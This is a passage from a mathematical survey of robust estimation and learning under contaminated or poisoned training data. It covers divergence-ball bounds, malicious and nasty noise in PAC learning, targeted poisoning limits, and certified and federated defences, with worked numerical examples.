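These guarantees are weak when the adversary's budget is a fraction of false records. Because H² ≤ 2TV, a ball of radius τ = √(2ε) contains every distribution that total variation contamination at level ε can produce. Chen and colleagues use the same radius for Huber contamination. At ε = 0.05 the radius is 0.316, so the tests separate two clean distributions only if their Hellinger distance is more than 0.632. For normal distributions with unit variance whose means differ by d, H² = 2 − 2exp(−d²/8), so this requires d > 1.34. A Huber adversary with the same ε can make two such distributions indistinguishable only if their means differ by at most 0.13.

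Part of this tenfold gap comes from using a larger radius than necessary. Huber contamination at level ε moves a distribution by at most √(2 − 2√(1 − ε)) in Hellinger distance, or 0.225 here, which lowers the threshold from 1.34 to 0.92. The dependence on ε is the larger problem. With the original radius, reducing ε from 0.05 to 0.01 lowers the Hellinger threshold only from 1.34 to 0.57, but the total variation figure falls from 0.13 to 0.025. The Hellinger argument guarantees an error of order √ε, while Chen and colleagues attain order ε with a test based on total variation.

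The loss arises because the ball contains attacks that the contamination model rules out. The ball of radius 0.316 around N(0,1) includes N(0.64,1), a shift of the entire curve that an adversary who controls 5% of the data cannot produce. N(0.64,1) is just as close to N(1.28,1), so no estimator can guarantee an error below 0.64 against every distribution in such balls.

For some pairs of distributions, though, the Hellinger calculation is accurate. Vallinayagam and colleagues show that contamination below order H² never changes the order of the number of records a test needs. Suppose P0 and P1 are alike except that P1 produces a certain value 1% of the time and P0 never does. Then H² is about 0.01, and a contamination level ε of about 1% makes the two indistinguishable. For normal curves 0.1 apart, this takes an ε about 15 times H². The √ε guarantee is therefore looser than necessary for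 the normal centre, but no general argument based on H alone can improve it.

ρ-estimators, modern descendants of these tests, compare candidate distributions in pairs using bounded scores. *Rho-estimators revisited* (2016) bounds their error by a clean term plus the Hellinger distance from the observed distribution to the model. The bound also holds for independent records that come from different distributions. *Tests and estimation strategies associated to some loss functions* (2020) calls the bound for the normal model "disappointing" compared with the bound for estimators based on total variation. It also describes a family of densities for which the ρ-estimator's error is roughly the square of the median's, and therefore much smaller.

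The bound can also overstate the actual error. *Une alternative robuste au maximum de vraisemblance* (2017), a French survey, analyses a contaminated uniform distribution whose position is unknown. The ρ-estimator estimates the position with an error of order 1/n when less than half of the data is false, even though the Hellinger distance to the model does not shrink.

### Recovering the rate for normal mixtures

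A learner can avoid much of the √ε loss by using total variation to handle the contamination, then converting the distance between the clean distribution and the estimate to Hellinger distance. If both distributions belong to the clean class, their Hellinger distance may be much smaller than the general inequality H ≤ √(2TV) implies. For two nearby normal distributions, H is only about 1.25 times TV.

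Jung and Gao (2026), in *Sharp Inequalities between Total Variation and Hellinger Distances for Gaussian Mixtures*, extend this idea to blends of any number of normal curves with standard deviation 1 and centres in a bounded region. Up to constants, they prove that

H ≤ TV^(1 − c/log log(1/TV)),

where c can be any number above 2. The exponent approaches 1 as TV approaches 0. They also construct pairs of mixtures for which the inequality fails if c is 0.33, so H is not simply proportional to TV in this class.

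The proof divides the difference between two mixtures by a normal density and expands the result in Hermite polynomials. The coefficients are differences between the moments of the two sets of centres. Because the centres are bounded, the coefficients shrink very fast, and a low-degree polynomial captures nearly all of the difference. Total variation corresponds to the average size of this polynomial, and Hellinger distance roughly to its root mean square. For a polynomial of degree k, the root mean square is at most about e^k times the average size. The required degree is about 2log(1/TV)/log log(1/TV), which yields the exponent.

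With enough records, the best possible Hellinger error under Huber contamination is therefore ε raised to a power that approaches 1 as ε shrinks, instead of √ε. But with c = 2, the upper bound improves on the general inequality's exponent of 1/2 only when ε is below about 10⁻²⁴. At ε = 10⁻⁶, the exponent is 0.24 in the upper bound and 0.87 in the lower bound, so the two results leave a wide gap at realistic contamination levels. The estimator that achieves the upper bound has no known efficient algorithm, and Jung and Gao conjecture that the usual maximum likelihood method for mixtures depends on ε far less favourably.

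### Chi-squared and KL balls

Chi-squared divergence gives a direct bound on how far contamination can move an average. Let P be the clean distribution, Q the observed one, and f any function of a record. Since p and q both integrate to 1, subtracting the constant E_P f from f changes nothing:

E_Q f − E_P f = ∫(f − E_P f)(q − p) = ∫ [(f − E_P f)√p] × [(q − p)/√p].

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the integral of a product by the square root of the product of the two integrated squares. Here those integrals are Var_P f and χ²(Q‖P), so

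|E_Q f − E_P f| ≤ √(χ²(Q‖P) × Var_P f).

When the adversary adds 0.1 to every standard normal record, the mean shifts by 0.1. χ²(Q‖P) is 0.01005, which gives a bound of 0.1002 on that shift.

The same inequality shows why a chi-squared ball excludes arbitrary outliers. If f is 1 for records in some region A and 0 elsewhere, the adversary can add at most √(χ²(Q‖P) × P(A)) to the probability of A. If P is standard normal and χ²(Q‖P) is at most 0.01, the adversary can add no more than 0.06 percentage points to the probability of a value above 4, and less than one in a trillion to the probability of a value above 10.

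Reversing the divergence allows for outliers but weakens the guarantee. Under Huber contamination, χ²(P‖Q) is at most ε/(1 − ε), wherever the false records lie. The bound then uses the variance of the observed distribution, which the outliers inflate. With 5% of records at 100, that variance is about 476, and the bound on the shift is √(0.0526 × 476) = 5.0, which is the shift the attack causes.

KL balls behave similarly. If the clean data are N(0,1), a budget of κ on KL(Q‖P) limits the shift of the mean to √(2κ), and shifting the whole distribution reaches this limit. *Robust hypothesis testing with a relative entropy tolerance* (2007) derives the best test for KL balls around two known distributions. It flattens the likelihood ratio near 1, whereas Huber's test flattens the extremes. The difference fits the two adversaries, since Huber contamination limits the share of false records but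 not how extreme they are, while extreme false records use up a KL budget quickly.

### Attackers who cannot see the data

KL divergence is also useful for proving lower bounds, because it adds up over independent records. If two candidate distributions have KL divergence D for one record, they have divergence nD for n records. When nD is small, no test can reliably tell the candidates apart. Le Cam's method uses this to prove a lower bound on the minimax risk. An attacker who halves D doubles the number of records the learner needs to tell the candidates apart.

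*Blind Attacks on Machine Learners* (Beatson, Wang and Liu, 2016) applied this reasoning to an attacker who injects false records without knowing the sample, the learner's algorithm or the true distribution. The attacker knows only which family the true distribution belongs to. In one example, a person submits invented data to an online service to stop it from inferring their income or medical history.

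Their *informed learner* knows both the fraction ε of false records and the distribution that produced them. The attacker spreads false records evenly over the space of possible values, which has volume V. This puts a floor under the observed density, so no record can strongly favour one candidate over another. In the lower bound, n records count as at most

n × V(1 − ε)²/ε.

With V = 1 and ε = 0.7, 10,000 records are equivalent to about 1,300 clean ones, fewer than the 3,000 genuine records among them. For linear regression with d inputs and noise of size σ, the error is at least of order σ√(dε/n)/(1 − ε) in a well-balanced design. With ten inputs and the same n and ε, this expression equals 0.088σ, compared with 0.032σ for clean data.

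The *blind learner* of Beatson and colleagues knows ε, the fraction of false records, but knows only the family that the false distribution belongs to. The attacker can mimic genuine data: when one of two candidate distributions is true, the false records come from the other. If the candidates are coins with 60% and 40% heads and a quarter of the tosses are false, the observed rates become 55% and 45%. Beatson and colleagues prove that n records count as at most n(1 − 2ε)²/ε genuine records for this learner. At ε = 0.4, 10,000 records count as at most 1,000.

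These bounds are uninformative at low contamination levels. The blind learner's formula gives no reduction below ε = 0.25, although the learner in the coin example already needs about four times as many tosses when a quarter of them are false. With V = 1, the informed learner's bound improves on discarding the false records only when more than half are false. Beatson and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds may not be tight. Both bounds also shrink to zero as n grows. This is reasonable for an informed learner, who can correct for a known distribution of false records. For a blind learner facing a rich enough family of attacks, the two-point argument from the 1960s gives a stronger bound, because it leaves an error that no amount of data removes.

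Xu, Bello and Honorio (2020), in *Fundamental Limits of Adversarial Learning*, instead give the adversary a total variation budget β and add a term to Le Cam's bound:

minimax risk ≥ (gap/4) × (overlap + δ).

The gap is the difference between the targets of two clean distributions, and the overlap is the integral of the smaller of their sample densities. The new term δ represents the adversary's contribution. For the mean of a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, the bound becomes (0.61 + 2δ)/(8√n). This form is useful because δ can be studied separately from the learning problem, as Xu and colleagues do for Gaussian and uniform noise.

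However, they limit δ only from above, so it could be zero, which gives Le Cam's original bound. They also state that δ is at most 2β, which overlooks how total variation grows with the sample. A mean shift of 0.1 produces a total variation of 0.04 for one normally distributed record but 0.68 for 400 records together. To keep the sample-level distance below 0.01 with 10,000 records, their Gaussian noise may shift the mean by only 0.0002. The lower bound then rises from 0.00076 to at most 0.00081. An adversary with a budget of 0.01 per record can force an error of 0.025 by making two normal distributions identical, so the extension accounts for very little of the possible harm.

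### From a divergence ball to a certificate on loss

A divergence ball can also provide a guarantee for a particular trained model. The learner calculates the model's highest average loss over all distributions in a ball around the training data. If the clean distribution lies in the ball, the model's average loss on clean data cannot exceed this value. To train a model, the learner chooses the one with the smallest worst-case loss.

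Bennouna, Lucas and Van Parys (2023), in *Certified Robust Neural Networks*, build such a set in two stages, because a KL ball alone would not cover arbitrary poisoned records. The first stage allows up to a fraction α of the training data to be replaced, and can also allow small changes to every record. The second adds a KL ball of radius r to account for the difference between a finite sample and the distribution it came from. The direction of KL they use lets the clean distribution include records that the sample lacks. If less than a fraction α of the n training records is poisoned, the worst-case loss is an upper bound for all models at once with probability at least 1 − exp(−rn + constant).

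Suppose a classifier gets 10% of its training examples wrong and α is 0.05. In the worst case, it gets every poisoned example right and would get all the clean examples they replaced wrong, so the error rate rises to 15%. With r = 0.001, the KL ball raises the limit to about 16.6%. At 10,000 records, the main part of the failure probability is e^(−10), or about 0.00005.

The constant in the exponent does not depend on the number of weights in the network, which matters because neural networks often have more weights than training examples. It does depend on the size of the space of possible records, which is enormous for images, so the probability at a realistic sample size could be much less favourable than e^(−rn) suggests.

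The algorithm computes the loss on each record and gives more weight to records with high loss. Bennouna and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, after randomly changing up to 25% of the training labels. Setting α above zero reduced the test loss, especially at higher corruption levels, but setting it too high made the model too conservative. The computed training loss stayed above the test loss when α was about equal to or greater than the true corruption level.

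This evidence is encouraging but limited, since random label changes are much milder than the worst attack the theorem covers. The software also approximates the worst-case loss, using the highest loss in each small batch instead of the highest over all possible records. This approximation can be too low, so the theorem's guarantee does not strictly apply to the reported number.

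## 1985 to 2026: classifiers trained on corrupted examples

While statisticians studied contaminated averages, computer scientists found similar limits for classifiers, rules that give each input one of two labels. Leslie Valiant proposed the standard model, *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning, in 1984. The learner sees n examples drawn from an unknown distribution and labelled by an unknown rule from a known class. The *error* of its classifier is the probability of mislabelling a new, clean input. The learner must keep this error below a chosen level with high probability, for every rule in the class and every input distribution.

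How many examples this takes depends on the *VC dimension* of the class, d, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that rules in the class can label in every possible combination. Rules of the form "label x as 1 if it is above t" have d = 1, since none of them labels a smaller number 1 and a larger number 0. Straight-line boundaries in the plane have d = 3. A class is learnable in Valiant's sense exactly when d is finite, and d can be small even if the class contains infinitely many rules. On clean data, the error falls like d/n if the class contains a perfect classifier. Otherwise, the excess over the error of the best classifier in the class falls like √(d/n).

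### Malicious errors

Valiant added an adversary to the model in 1985. Each example independently has probability η of coming under the adversary's control, and the adversary may replace the examples it controls with anything. (Learning theorists write η for the contamination level because ε already stands for the error.) The adversary knows the true rule, the input distribution and the learner's internal state, and has unlimited computing power. This version is close to Huber contamination because chance decides which examples the adversary controls. Valiant's algorithms tolerated only low rates of such errors, and he suspected that no learner could do much better.

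Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, proved him right in 1993. For almost any class of rules, no learner can guarantee an error below η/(1 − η), however many examples it sees. At η = 0.05 the limit is 0.053. Their "method of induced distributions" is the indistinguishability construction of robust statistics, applied to labelled examples. A simplified version needs only one disputed input, u:

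1. Rules A and B agree on every input except u, which makes up 5.26% of clean inputs. A labels u as 1 and B labels it as 0.
2. If A is the true rule, the adversary turns the 5% of examples it controls into copies of u labelled 0. The genuine copies of u, all labelled 1, make up 0.95 × 5.26% = 5% of the data.
3. If B is the true rule, the adversary adds copies of u labelled 1, and the genuine copies are labelled 0.
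4. Either way, 5% of the data is u with label 1, 5% is u with label 0, and 90% is other inputs with labels on which A and B agree.

Any label the classifier gives u is wrong under one of the two rules, and that mistake adds 5.26% error. In general, the two cases match when u's clean probability w satisfies (1 − η)w = η, so w = η/(1 − η). Kearns and Li use four inputs instead of one because their learner requests positive and negative examples separately and must be accurate on both.

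The limit assumes that the classifier always gives u the same label. A classifier that chooses u's label by coin toss each time has an error of only 2.6% under either rule. Kearns and Li remark that their results also hold for classifiers that toss coins, but this example shows that the limit does not. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, state the limit for deterministic classifiers only. Since A and B disagree on 5.26% of inputs, any classifier's errors under the two rules add up to at least that much, so coin tossing can at best halve the limit. A survey, *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), gives the bound in this weaker form, equivalent to a minimum error of η/(2(1 − η)).

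Random labelling mistakes are far less harmful. If 5% of all labels are flipped at random, about 95% of the copies of u still have the correct label, and with enough data the learner can reach any desired accuracy. For many classes, efficient algorithms achieve this at any flip rate below one half.

With unlimited data and computing time, a learner can match the deterministic limit by choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples. The true rule disagrees with at most a fraction η of them, so the chosen rule does too. Even if the chosen rule disagrees only with clean examples, which make up 1 − η of the data, its error is at most η/(1 − η). The VC dimension affects only how many examples the learner needs before the observed disagreement rates are accurate for all rules in the class at once, so it does not appear in this bound.

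The VC dimension does matter if the learner uses only positive examples. Suppose there are t inputs, and each of t rules accepts all of them but one. The adversary supplies the excluded input as a false positive, so all t inputs turn up equally often under every rule and the learner cannot tell which one to reject. Kearns and Li show that such a learner cannot guarantee an error below (t − 1)η, where η is the contamination level, if it must succeed with probability above 1 − 1/t. A class of VC dimension d always allows this attack with t = d. For rules that require some combination of 21 yes-or-no attributes, the learner cannot guarantee an error below 0.1 when η is 0.005.

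### Nasty noise

Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz (2002), in *PAC learning with nasty noise*, study strong contamination in which the number of replacements is random but the adversary chooses which examples to replace. They prove that no learner can guarantee an error below 2η for any non-trivial class, and that a learner can get arbitrarily close to 2η if d is finite. At η = 0.05 the limit is 0.10, nearly twice the limit for malicious errors.

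The attack now works even if u makes up 10% of clean inputs, because the adversary can relabel half of the genuine copies and leave 5% of the data with each label. For the upper bound, the learner again picks the rule with the fewest disagreements. That rule disagrees with at most ηn of the observed examples and might also mislabel the ηn clean examples that the adversary removed, for a total of 2ηn. The 2η limit again applies to deterministic classifiers, and labelling u by coin toss would reduce the error in this example to 5%.

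Searching through every rule in a class can take too long to be practical, so Blanc and colleagues study how much the nasty adversary's extra choice raises the error of a learner with limited computing time. The increase is small if the learner has to work for every input distribution. They show how to convert any efficient learner of this kind with error ε under malicious noise into one whose error under nasty noise is at most 1.01 × (ε(1 − η) + η). With the best possible ε, which is η/(1 − η), this bound is 1.01 × 2η. The proof splits the nasty adversary's changes into deleting clean examples and adding false ones. Deleting examples only changes the distribution of inputs, which such a learner can already handle, and a malicious adversary also adds false examples. The proof then uses a general equivalence between attackers who see the sample and attackers who do not.

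The result is very different if the learner only has to work for one known input distribution. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, Blanc and colleagues construct classes that an efficient algorithm can learn accurately despite malicious noise at rate η, but that no efficient algorithm can learn to even 51% accuracy under nasty noise at rate η/100, or any smaller fixed fraction of η. In these classes, the labels of some inputs encode a secret key, and the remaining labels look random to anyone without it. If a malicious adversary adds copies of a key input with the opposite label, the learner can see the contradiction and treat that part of the key as unreliable. A nasty adversary can also remove the genuine copies, so the learner sees no contradiction. The construction is artificial, and for a broad family of algorithms that ignore contradictory pairs of examples, the tolerable rates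 of malicious and nasty noise differ by at most a factor of about two.

### Distances limited to what a classifier can express

Total variation compares two distributions on every possible event, but a classifier's error depends on far fewer. The *H-divergence* is the largest difference in probability over the events that a hypothesis class H can express:

d_H(P, Q) = sup { |P(h(x) = 1) − Q(h(x) = 1)| : h in H }.

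The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event, though some papers define it as twice this amount. Bounding errors only requires comparing the probabilities of events of the form "h gives this example the wrong label", where h is a classifier in the class. If these probabilities differ by at most Δ between the clean and observed distributions, each classifier's error also differs by at most Δ. A learner that minimizes the observed error then picks a classifier whose clean error is within 2Δ of the lowest in the class.

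The restriction can make a large difference. Rounding standard normal data to three decimal places changes the distribution by the maximum possible amount in total variation, but by only about 0.0002 in H-divergence for threshold rules, because that is the most probability that rounding can move across any threshold. A clean sample is also close to its source in H-divergence, at a distance of order √(d/n), or about 0.03 for d = 10 and n = 10,000. Donoho and Liu's solution for finite samples amounts to using the H-divergence for threshold rules.

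*Near Optimal Robust Federated Learning Against Data Poisoning Attack* (Yu and Fang, 2026) uses H-divergence to measure how much poison remains after a defence. In federated learning, many workers train one model without pooling their data. Each worker holds n examples, and an adversary has corrupted the data of a fraction of the workers. The defence trains a discriminator, a model whose average output varies as much as possible from one worker's data to another's, and gives less weight to workers whose data stand out. The *effective poison rate* is the H-divergence between the clean distribution and the reweighted training data. For example, if poisoned workers hold 20% of the data but receive 1% of the weight, they can contribute at most 0.01 to the effective poison rate.

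As the number of workers grows, the extra error caused by the attack falls to order 1/√n for a fixed VC dimension, where n is the number of examples per worker. Yu and Fang prove a matching lower bound. With 100 examples per worker, this error is about 0.1, and adding workers does not reduce it further, because a corrupted data set that differs from the clean distribution by no more than ordinary sampling error looks like an honest one. If honest workers' data also differ from one another, the error has a second term that depends on how much they differ.

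In tests on handwritten digits and small photographs, the method kept test accuracy higher than earlier defences did and made attacks succeed less often. Yu and Fang report the effective poison rate alongside the extra error because an adversary can benefit from an attack that barely changes a model's average accuracy.

### Targeted poisoning

*On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) studies an adversary who wants to cause an error on one test input, as a loan applicant might tamper with a bank's training data to change a single decision. The adversary sees the clean sample and the test input, then replaces up to ηn of the n training examples. The targeted error is the probability, over a random clean sample and a random test input, that some permitted replacement causes an error on that input.

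If the class contains a perfect classifier, the best achievable targeted error is provably of order dη, where d is the VC dimension. For d = 10 and η = 0.001, dη is 0.01. At the same η, the limit on average error under nasty noise is 0.002, whatever the VC dimension.

The factor of d can be explained with an example of ten inputs that the class can label in every combination. Nine of them are rare, each making up slightly less than 0.1% of the data, and the tenth makes up the rest. If the test input is rare, the adversary's budget is enough to replace every training example of it. The labels of the other inputs don't help predict the missing label, so the learner can only guess. Rare inputs come up about 0.9% of the time and half of the guesses are wrong, so the targeted error is about 0.45%.

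An adversary who wants to raise the average error must choose one poisoned training set for all test inputs, and a budget of 0.1% can erase only one of the nine rare inputs. A targeted adversary can prepare a different training set for each test input, using the whole budget each time. A larger d gives the targeted adversary more rare inputs to attack.

The learner that achieves an error of order dη divides the sample into about 7ηn blocks, trains a classifier on each and takes a majority vote. With 100,000 examples and η = 0.001, there are 700 blocks of about 143 examples. The adversary can change 100 examples and therefore at most 100 votes. To reverse the majority, it also needs at least 250 wrong votes from classifiers trained on clean blocks. Each of these classifiers has an error of order d/143, or 7dη, so at most 2.8 times that share of inputs can receive 250 such votes. Larger blocks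 would make each classifier more accurate, but there would be fewer votes, so the adversary could reverse the majority more easily. The lethal dose conjecture of 2022 extends this trade-off to learning in general.

The constants are large. This calculation gives roughly 20dη, or 0.2 in the example, compared with 0.0045 in the attack on rare inputs. Hanneke and colleagues did not try to optimize the constants, and they list closing the gap as an open problem.

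The vote also provides a certificate for each prediction. If 600 classifiers choose one label and 100 the other, the adversary must change at least 250 blocks to produce a tie, so replacing 249 training examples cannot change the prediction. The certificate does not guarantee that the prediction is correct.

One drawback is that a majority vote of linear classifiers is usually not linear. Hanneke and colleagues also construct a learner for d-dimensional data that outputs a single linear classifier, but its error bound is of order d³η. With d = 10 and η = 0.001, d³η equals 1, the highest possible error rate, so the bound is uninformative.

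### Targeted poisoning without a perfect classifier

Voting works because classifiers trained on clean data rarely disagree when a perfect rule exists. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, had shown that a deterministic learner is vulnerable when its prediction varies from one training sample to another. If it has a non-negligible chance of failing on some test input, an adversary who replaces about √n of the n training examples can make it fail on that input almost every time, even using only correctly labeled replacements.

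In the *agnostic* setting, where no classifier in the class need be perfect, such variation can be unavoidable. Suppose a learner sees 10,000 tosses of a coin and must predict the next one. If the coin is fair, any prediction is wrong half the time. A learner that predicts the majority result is vulnerable because the number of heads typically differs from 5,000 by only about 50. An adversary who knows the next toss and can change 150 of the recorded ones, or 1.5%, can nearly always make the majority result wrong, which raises the error from 50% to more than 99%.

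Hanneke and colleagues prove that for every deterministic learner, there is a distribution on which an adversary can force an error about twice that of the best classifier. They also give a deterministic learner whose targeted error is at most a constant times the best classifier's error, plus a term of order dη.

*Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) shows that randomized learners avoid this multiplication of the error. The smallest excess they can achieve over the best classifier's error is of order √(dη), up to logarithmic factors. With d = 10 and η = 0.001, √(dη) is 0.1, ten times the figure for a class that contains a perfect classifier.

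In the coin example, the learner can pick a random subsample of 67 tosses and predict its majority. The adversary changes about one of the 67 on average, while the number of heads in the subsample varies by about 4 by chance. The adversary can therefore raise the error only from 50% to about 60%. In a subsample of size k, the attack adds an error of order η√k. But a small subsample makes the learner worse at recognizing a slightly biased coin, which adds an error of order 1/√k. Both errors are of order √η when k = 1/η.

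No learner can do better than order √η. Suppose η = 0.01 and the learner predicts a coin's next toss from a record of earlier tosses. A learner that is accurate on clean data must usually predict tails when the coin lands heads 40% of the time, and heads when it lands heads 60% of the time. Its probability of predicting heads therefore rises by a constant amount across that range. If we divide the range into ten intervals of width 0.02, the probability must rise by order 0.1 in at least one of them. The adversary chooses a coin in the middle of that interval. It then raises the recorded share of heads by 0.01 if the next toss is tails, and lowers it by 0.01 if the next toss is heads.

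With d different coins in equal numbers, only 1/d of the examples concern the target coin. An adversary who uses its whole budget on those examples can corrupt a fraction dη of them, so the excess error becomes √(dη). If the adversary chose the biases in a pattern, the learner might still work out the target coin's bias from the other coins. Chornomaz and colleagues rule this out by drawing each bias independently from a distribution that is hard for every learner.

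For a general class of m classifiers, their learner chooses one at random, with probability proportional to exp(−t × observed error), where t = √(log m/η). With 100 classifiers and η = 0.001, t is about 68, so a classifier whose observed error is one percentage point higher is about half as likely to be chosen. Poisoning can change each observed error by at most η, so here it changes each classifier's probability by at most about 15%. For an infinite class, the learner first uses a small random subsample to select a finite set of representative classifiers. With d = 10 and η = 0.001, this subsample has about 50 examples, so it usually contains no poisoned ones.

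The learner does not have to keep its random choices secret. Chornomaz and colleagues convert any randomized learner into one that draws a single number r between 0 and 1 and predicts 1 if r is below the original learner's probability of predicting 1. If poisoning can lower that probability from 0.5 to 0.4, the prediction changes only when r lies between those two values, so an adversary who knows r succeeds no more often than one who does not. Once r is known, the learner is deterministic and would fail almost every time on some coins, but the adversary has to choose the coin before the learner draws r.

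The limits compare as follows at η = 0.001. The targeted rows give orders of magnitude and ignore constants and logarithms.

| Setting | Limit | d = 10 | d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, malicious noise | η/(1 − η) | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Average error, nasty noise | 2η | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Targeted error, perfect classifier exists | dη | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Targeted excess error, no perfect classifier | √(dη) | 0.1 | 0.3 |

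The agnostic guarantee is much weaker in practice than its order suggests. Chornomaz and colleagues prove that the excess error is at most 36√(dη) × log(e/(dη)), and that for some distribution it is at least √(dη)/36. At d = 10 and η = 0.001, the lower bound is 0.003 and the upper bound is 20, which is uninformative because excess error cannot exceed 1. With d still at 10, the upper bound drops below 1 only when η is less than about 4 in ten million. More data would not remove the lower bound, because for every learner there is a single fixed distribution on which an adversary can force an excess error of order √(dη) at infinitely many sample sizes.

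## 2015 to 2018: a general error rate for contaminated samples

A learner with a finite contaminated sample faces both the clean rate and the contamination term described by the modulus of continuity. In two papers written between 2015 and 2017, Mengjie Chen, Chao Gao and Zhao Ren worked out how the two errors combine. They proved a lower bound that covers every estimation problem under Huber contamination and constructed an estimator that attains it in many problems where the loss is total variation distance.

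### A lower bound with two terms

Suppose that with n clean records, every estimator has at least some fixed probability of an error of r or more for some distribution in the clean class. In their paper on covariance matrices, Chen and colleagues prove that at contamination level ε, no estimator can avoid an error of order

max{ r, ω(ε/(1 − ε)) },

where ω is the modulus of continuity for the chosen loss.

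The adversary has two ways to force this error. It can set the false distribution Q equal to the clean distribution P, which leaves the data clean and the problem as hard as before. Or it can make two clean distributions identical after contamination, which forces an error of at least half the modulus. The second strategy causes more error once the sample is large. The sum of the two terms is at most twice the larger one, so a rate written as a sum, such as √(d/n) + ε, has the same order as the maximum.

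An analyst who knows the clean rate only has to calculate the modulus. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals* (2024), for example, proves a lower bound of order 1/√n for clean data and then uses the theorem to extend it to 1/√n + ε. *Density Estimation with Contaminated Data* (2017) applies the theorem to the value of a density at a single point. In their polling problem, Bateni and Dalalyan show that the lower bound for Huber contamination also holds for stronger adversaries, including one who sees the sample.

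The two terms are equal at a contamination level ε\*, the highest level at which the clean rate still holds. For the centre of a normal distribution in 25 dimensions, the clean rate with 10,000 records is √(25/10,000) = 0.05. Ignoring constants, ε\* is also 5%, or 500 false records. With a million records, the clean rate is 0.005, so ε\* falls to 0.5%, but the number of false records allowed rises to 5,000.

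The modulus can be much larger than ε. In one example from the covariance paper, finding the few directions in which high-dimensional data vary most, the contamination term is ε/λ. Here λ measures how far the variance in those directions exceeds the variance in the others. If ε = 0.01 and λ = 0.1, the term is 0.1, ten times ε.

### Testing two candidates by counting

To show that an estimator can attain the lower bound, Chen and colleagues begin with the choice between two known distributions, P0 and P1. They use a test that Luc Devroye and Gábor Lugosi had called the Scheffé estimate in a book on density estimation:

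1. Find the event A on which the candidates differ most. This is the set of values where p0 exceeds p1, and P0(A) − P1(A) is the total variation distance between the candidates.
2. Count the share of records that fall in A.
3. Choose the candidate whose predicted probability for A is closer to that share.

For N(0,1) against N(1,1), A is the set of values below 0.5. N(0,1) puts 69.1% of its probability there and N(1,1) puts 30.9%, so the test chooses N(0,1) if more than half of the records are below 0.5. This is the same as choosing the candidate whose centre is closer to the median. A false record at 100 counts the same as one at 0.6, and each cancels only one record below 0.5.

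The proof of the error bound is short. Suppose the clean distribution is P0, and write TV for the distance between the candidates. The test can go wrong only if the observed share of A differs from P0(A) by at least TV/2. Contamination can account for at most ε of this difference, so chance must account for at least TV/2 − ε. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, says that the share of n independent records in a fixed event differs from its expected value by t or more with probability at most 2exp(−2nt²). Substituting t = TV/2 − ε and adding the same bound for P1 gives

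sum of the two worst-case errors ≤ 4 exp(−n(TV − 2ε)²/2),  for TV > 2ε.

In the example, TV is 0.383. With ε = 0.05, the bound is 0.07 at 100 records and 0.001 at 200.

No test can improve on the condition TV > 2ε under total variation contamination, because the adversary can make any closer pair of distributions indistinguishable. At ε = 0.05, the Scheffé test can separate normal distributions whose centres are more than 0.25 apart, while the Hellinger tests of Le Cam and Birgé need them to be more than 1.34 apart. Unlike Huber's clipped test, the Scheffé test does not need ε as an input. Chen and colleagues claim as new only the exponent in the error bound, which earlier users of the test had not worked out.

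### A tournament over the clean class

A clean class usually contains infinitely many distributions, so the analyst first replaces it with a *δ-cover*, a finite list of candidates such that every distribution in the class is within total variation distance δ of one of them. Let M(δ) be the size of the smallest δ-cover. The Scheffé test then compares every pair of candidates, and the estimate is the candidate that wins the most comparisons.

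The candidate closest to the clean distribution may lose to a near neighbour, but the winner is unlikely to be far away. Let J be the closest candidate, and let η be a distance greater than 8(ε + δ).

1. J is within δ of the clean distribution, so the observed distribution is within ε + δ of J.
2. With high probability, J beats every candidate further than η/4 from it. If there are N other candidates within η/4, J loses at most N matches.
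3. Now take a candidate K that is further than η from J. All N of J's near neighbours are much closer to the observed distribution than K is, and so is J. With high probability K loses to all of them, which makes at least N + 1 losses.
4. K therefore has more losses than J and cannot win the tournament. The winner is within η of J, and so within η + δ of the clean distribution.

There are fewer than M(δ)² matches, and adding up their error probabilities shows that the estimate misses by more than η + δ with probability at most

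4 M(δ)² exp(−n(η/4 − 2(ε + δ))²/2).

The exponent has to outweigh the logarithm of the number of matches, so η must be of order ε + δ + √(log M(δ)/n). A finer cover contains a candidate closer to the truth, but it also has more rivals that might win by luck. With the best choice of δ, the error in total variation is of order

max{ ε, min over δ of [δ + √(log M(δ)/n)] }.

The analyst needs the sample size and the cover to set up the tournament, but not the contamination level.

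The theorem's constants are large. Suppose the clean distribution is N(θ,1) with θ between −5 and 5, ε is 0.01 and there are 10,000 records. A list of 2,000 centres spaced 0.005 apart is a cover with δ = 0.001. Allowing a 1% chance of failure, the formula guarantees a total variation error of at most 0.35, equivalent to missing the centre by 0.9 standard deviations. The median has a worst-case bias of 0.013 here and a random error of about the same size. Even with unlimited data and an ever finer cover, the tournament's guarantee approaches 8ε, compared with 2ε for the minimum distance estimator of Donoho and Liu. The theorem is much more useful for finding how the error scales in a new problem than for calculating the error in a given data set.

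### Smooth densities

The main example in *A General Decision Theory* is a density on the interval from 0 to 1 with smoothness β. Roughly, β = 1 means the density's slope is bounded, and β = 2 means the slope changes at a bounded rate.

A rough count gives the size of the cover needed when β = 1 and the density's slope is at most 1. If we divide the interval into 1/δ cells of width δ, the density rises by about δ, falls by about δ or stays roughly level from one cell to the next. Three choices per cell give about 3^(1/δ) candidates, so log M(δ) is of order 1/δ. For general β, log M(δ) is of order δ^(−1/β).

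Setting δ equal to √(log M(δ)/n) then gives δ = n^(−β/(2β+1)). Birgé (1986), in *On Estimating a Density Using Hellinger Distance and Some Other Strange Facts*, used the same kind of calculation for clean data and obtained n^(−1/3) for densities of limited slope. The L1 error, ∫|f̂ − f|, is twice the total variation distance, so under Huber contamination it is of order

max{ n^(−β/(2β+1)), ε }.

The error rate for clean data still holds as long as ε is no larger than n^(−β/(2β+1)), which allows about n^((β+1)/(2β+1)) false records. The table omits constants and includes a parametric model for comparison.

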